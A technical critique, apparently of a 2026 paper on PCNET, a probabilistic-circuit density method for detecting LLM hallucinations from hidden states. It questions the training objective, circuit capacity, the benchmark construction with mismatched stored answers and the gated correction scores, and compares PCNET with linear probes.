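A normalizing flow cannot raise its likelihood merely by shrinking space, because the likelihood includes a term for how much the network stretches or shrinks it. PCNET has no such term, and the usual one cannot be computed because a map from 4,096 dimensions to 128 has no ordinary inverse. In principle, the network could lower the loss without limit by sending all factual states towards a single point. Weight decay, limits on the leaf widths or stopping after 50 passes may prevent this in practice. Even then, PCNET's score describes the density of z under a projection chosen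 to make that density high.

Nielsen and colleagues offer a proof that training converges to the right parameters as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the projected states follow a distribution the circuit can represent, and that only one set of parameters fits. But reordering the coordinates of z, along with the leaves, gives a second set that fits equally well. They also argue that the margin term leaves the limit unchanged, although a penalty with a fixed weight generally moves the optimum however much data there is, unless the penalty is zero at that optimum.

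### How much the circuit can represent

The circuit is small, with a depth of 4, a branching factor of 3 and about 1,000 nodes, or at most about eight nodes per coordinate. The published hyperparameters don't include the number of leaves per coordinate, which matters a great deal.

With only one leaf per coordinate, the sum nodes do nothing. All the children of a sum node have the same scope, so each child is the product of the same leaves. A weighted average of identical functions, with weights that add up to 1, is that same function. By induction, the whole circuit reduces to

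p(z) = ℓ₁(z₁) · ℓ₂(z₂) · … · ℓ₁₂₈(z₁₂₈),

which treats the 128 coordinates as independent. Its leaves could still have flexible shapes, but one could write the model down without any graph.

Several leaves per coordinate allow limited dependence between coordinates. If the branching factor means that each sum node has three children, a root over one split of the coordinates can represent at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats of mutual information between the two sides.

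Most of PCNET's capacity is therefore in the projection. A first layer with 4,096 inputs and 128 hidden units has 524,288 weights, about a thousand for each training example. The network can learn to produce nearly independent coordinates, which would suit a simple circuit. It can also learn to place factual and hallucinated states in different regions, which almost any density model would then separate. None of the experiments replaced the circuit with a single Gaussian or a logistic regression on z, so they don't show whether the circuit contributes anything.

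### Where the wrong answers came from

PCNET's detection tests use answers stored with the dataset, not answers that the language model wrote. In the published examples from TriviaQA, the wrong answer stored for "Who was Henry VIII's second wife?" is "PARIS". Other wrong answers give "Jonathan Swift" as the thing feared in thalassophobia, "Hugh Quarshie" as Sheffield United's nickname, and "ROBERT SCHUMANN" as the county whose highest point is Brown Willy. These wrong answers look like correct answers to other questions in the dataset.

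Mismatched answers are easy to detect because most are the wrong type for the question. A language model that is wrong about Henry VIII's second wife will usually name another of his wives. TruthfulQA's false answers are much closer to this kind of error, since they are misconceptions that people hold, and PCNET's AUROC on that dataset was between 0.66 and 0.81. If CoQA and SQuAD also used mismatched answers, that could explain the near-perfect scores on all three datasets.

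Supplied answers also put some baselines at a disadvantage. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, explains that methods that sample several new answers and measure how much they disagree produce a score that depends on the question, not on the supplied answer. If each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, both copies get the same score on average, so the AUROC is close to 0.5. In Aiersilan's experiments, no sampling method exceeded 0.541. This result doesn't show that these methods would fail on answers the model wrote itself.

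In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) criticize benchmarks with supplied answers more generally. A baseline that only compared the wording of each answer with a reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular hallucination benchmark, and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. This shows that true and false answers in these datasets often differ in ways unrelated to a model's knowledge. It doesn't prove that detectors rely on wording, because the baseline had access to the correct answers.

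### What the correction scores measure

The evaluation of the gate used 300 stored answers, half correct and half wrong. The "vanilla" score, which involves no correction, is therefore 0.50 on CoQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA for every language model from 1B to 8B parameters. It does not measure the models' accuracy.

The stored answers also appear to explain most of the benefit from gating. If the gate accepts a stored answer, the system returns it unchanged, as in the published example "CASTLE BAR", which keeps the dataset's capital letters. If the gate rejects the answer, the correction method writes a new one. With a perfect gate, the system would therefore score 1 on the correct half of the stored answers and match the method's ungated accuracy on the other half, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 · (ungated accuracy). The table compares this prediction with the reported exact-match scores on TriviaQA,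 averaged over the four models.

| Correction method | Ungated | Predicted with a perfect gate | Reported with PCNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ITI | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| AdaSteer | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SADI | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ICD | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| PC-LDCD | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The prediction is accurate to within about 0.03 for every method on TriviaQA and 0.05 on SQuAD. The score for ITI, which edits activations, rises from 0.02 to 0.50 even though ITI gets no better at answering questions. These gains confirm that PCNET can recognize the stored correct answers. In ordinary use there is no stored answer to return, so the relevant comparison would be with the unmodified model's output.

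A separate experiment compared PC-LDCD with retrieval, which adds relevant passages to the prompt. PC-LDCD's average exact-match score on TriviaQA across Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for retrieval. The same two models average about 0.71 in the main results. The 0.29 score may be closer to what a user would see.

According to the abstract, gating reduced the mean corruption rate to 53.7%, but the caption of the results table defines corruption rate as the share of correct answers that each method degrades *without* the gate. The result with the gate is the preservation rate, 79.3%. About 21% of correct answers are still lost if that rate is a share of all correct answers, or about 11% if it is a share of those the ungated method would have degraded. Preservation varies only from 77% to 79% across the six correction methods because they all use the same gate.

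Two of the three published examples of "corrupted" answers are correct. One is a full sentence stating that Botswana was known as Bechuanaland before 1966, and the other names Castlebar as the county town of Mayo. They probably count as corrupted because they are longer than the stored answer.

The multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA are better evidence for PC-LDCD, because they don't depend on returning a stored answer. PC-LDCD raised MC2, the share of probability that a model gives to the true options, from 0.50 to 0.72 on Mistral-7B and from 0.44 to 0.65 on Llama-3.1-8B. DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, lowered it on all four models. But PCNET was trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, while DoLa uses no labels.

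### Anomaly detection or classification

OOD detection and hallucination detection have different targets. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that OOD detection usually means finding inputs from classes absent from the training data, and that it is impractical to estimate the relevant statistics from a language model's training data.

PCNET replaces those statistics with 250 labelled factual states, so "in-distribution" means "resembles the factual examples". The analogy is weakest for misconceptions, because a false belief that many people repeat is familiar text. Obscure facts may also be unfamiliar even though they are true. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead links the two tasks through the model's uncertainty, and averages an uncertainty score over the decoding steps.

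Nielsen and colleagues make a reasonable case for a density score. It takes one pass, with no sampling or external fact-checker, and gives a continuous value that can control the strength of a correction. They attribute HaloScope's poor results on TruthfulQA to its lack of a principled density model. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the circuit treats the two classes asymmetrically, modeling only the factual states and using the hallucinated ones just to enforce a margin.

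Most of the detection performance nevertheless probably comes from the labels. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found, across three models and three datasets, that true and false supplied answers differ mainly by a shift in the average hidden state, along a direction with less than 3% of the total variance. Removing this direction reduced detection to chance. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, reached an average AUROC of 0.952.

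A density fitted only to factual states would barely detect such a shift. If both kinds of state are Gaussian with the same covariance, an AUROC of 0.952 for the best linear classifier means that their averages are 2.35 standard deviations apart along one direction. Under the exact density of the factual states, the average NLL of the hallucinated states is then only 2.35² / 2 ≈ 2.8 nats higher. With 4,096 coordinates, NLLs have a standard deviation of about 45 nats, so the AUROC of the density score is only about 0.52. Even if a projection to 128 dimensions kept the whole shift, the AUROC would be about 0.59. To do much better, the projection has to concentrate on the directions that separate the labelled examples, as a classifier does.

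The results with 100 training examples suggest the same conclusion. Fifty factual states are far too few to learn how 128 coordinates depend on one another, but they may be enough to find a direction in which mismatched answers stand out.

On TruthfulQA, linear classifiers have also done considerably better than PCNET. The table gives AUROCs on similar models.

| Model | PCNET | Linear, Aiersilan | Linear, Lee and colleagues |
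|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | – | 0.890 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | – | 0.940 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.904 | 0.940 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.914 | 0.953 |

The three studies used different test sets, and both sets of linear results are for the best layer. Lee and colleagues also had 4,135 labelled answers, but Aiersilan trained on only 280 and, like Nielsen and colleagues, compressed the language model's weights to 4 bits. Using one fixed layer would have lowered the linear scores by at most about 0.02. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression averaged 0.895 on TruthfulQA even at the last layer. A comparison on identical data could still narrow the gap, but these results give no reason to think PCNET's density model improves on a linear classifier.

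### New datasets and the model's own answers

A true anomaly detector should also flag kinds of hallucination that were not in its training data. Nielsen and colleagues did not train PCNET on one dataset and test it on another in any of their experiments.

Evidence on whether other detectors transfer to new data is mixed. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on selected neurons in six subject areas and five models. Their average AUROC was 0.783 when tested in the same area and 0.563 in a different one. Lee and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false answers was almost unrelated between datasets. Their classifier averaged 0.703 on a new dataset even after adapting to 500 examples from it, compared with 0.931 for a classifier trained on that dataset.

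Transfer worked better in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which tested Gemma 3 4B on three question-answering datasets. A classifier trained on TriviaQA reached 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions from web searches. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.837 to 0.943 after training on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved documents, and testing on HaluEval's question-answering task. Transfer to dialogue and summarization was weaker. The paper notes that a test split from the same dataset shares the training data's labelling conventions, so a good score on that split alone cannot show what a detector has learned. This limitation applies to all of PCNET's detection results.

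The gate's inputs also shift between training and use, from complete stored answers to unfinished text that the model is writing. Lee and colleagues tested the change from stored to generated answers on a small scale, using Qwen2.5-7B and 817 TruthfulQA answers. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.943 on stored answers, but the direction it relied on had an AUROC of only 0.477, no better than guessing, on answers the model generated.

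Hidden states can still be useful for detecting a model's own mistakes. On HaluBench, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored freely generated answers, two classifiers trained with labels reached about 0.91, while every method without labels was near chance. On 500 examples from RAGTruth, all 22 of their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The later *Grounding Probes* trained on the full RAGTruth training set and reached 0.894, or 0.859 when averaged over tasks, so the earlier failure was not due to a general limit of hidden states. Both results suggest that labels from the right setting matter more than the type of detector.

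Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that PCNET needs labelled factual and hallucinated states, which may be expensive to collect in a new domain. They note that they tested no model above 8B parameters and that PC-LDCD helps more with open-ended writing than with exact answers. For future work, they propose scoring the first token of an answer instead of the last, and scoring each step of a model's written reasoning to find where an error begins. Both would require either labels at a finer scale than whole answers or a density that works without labelled hallucinations.
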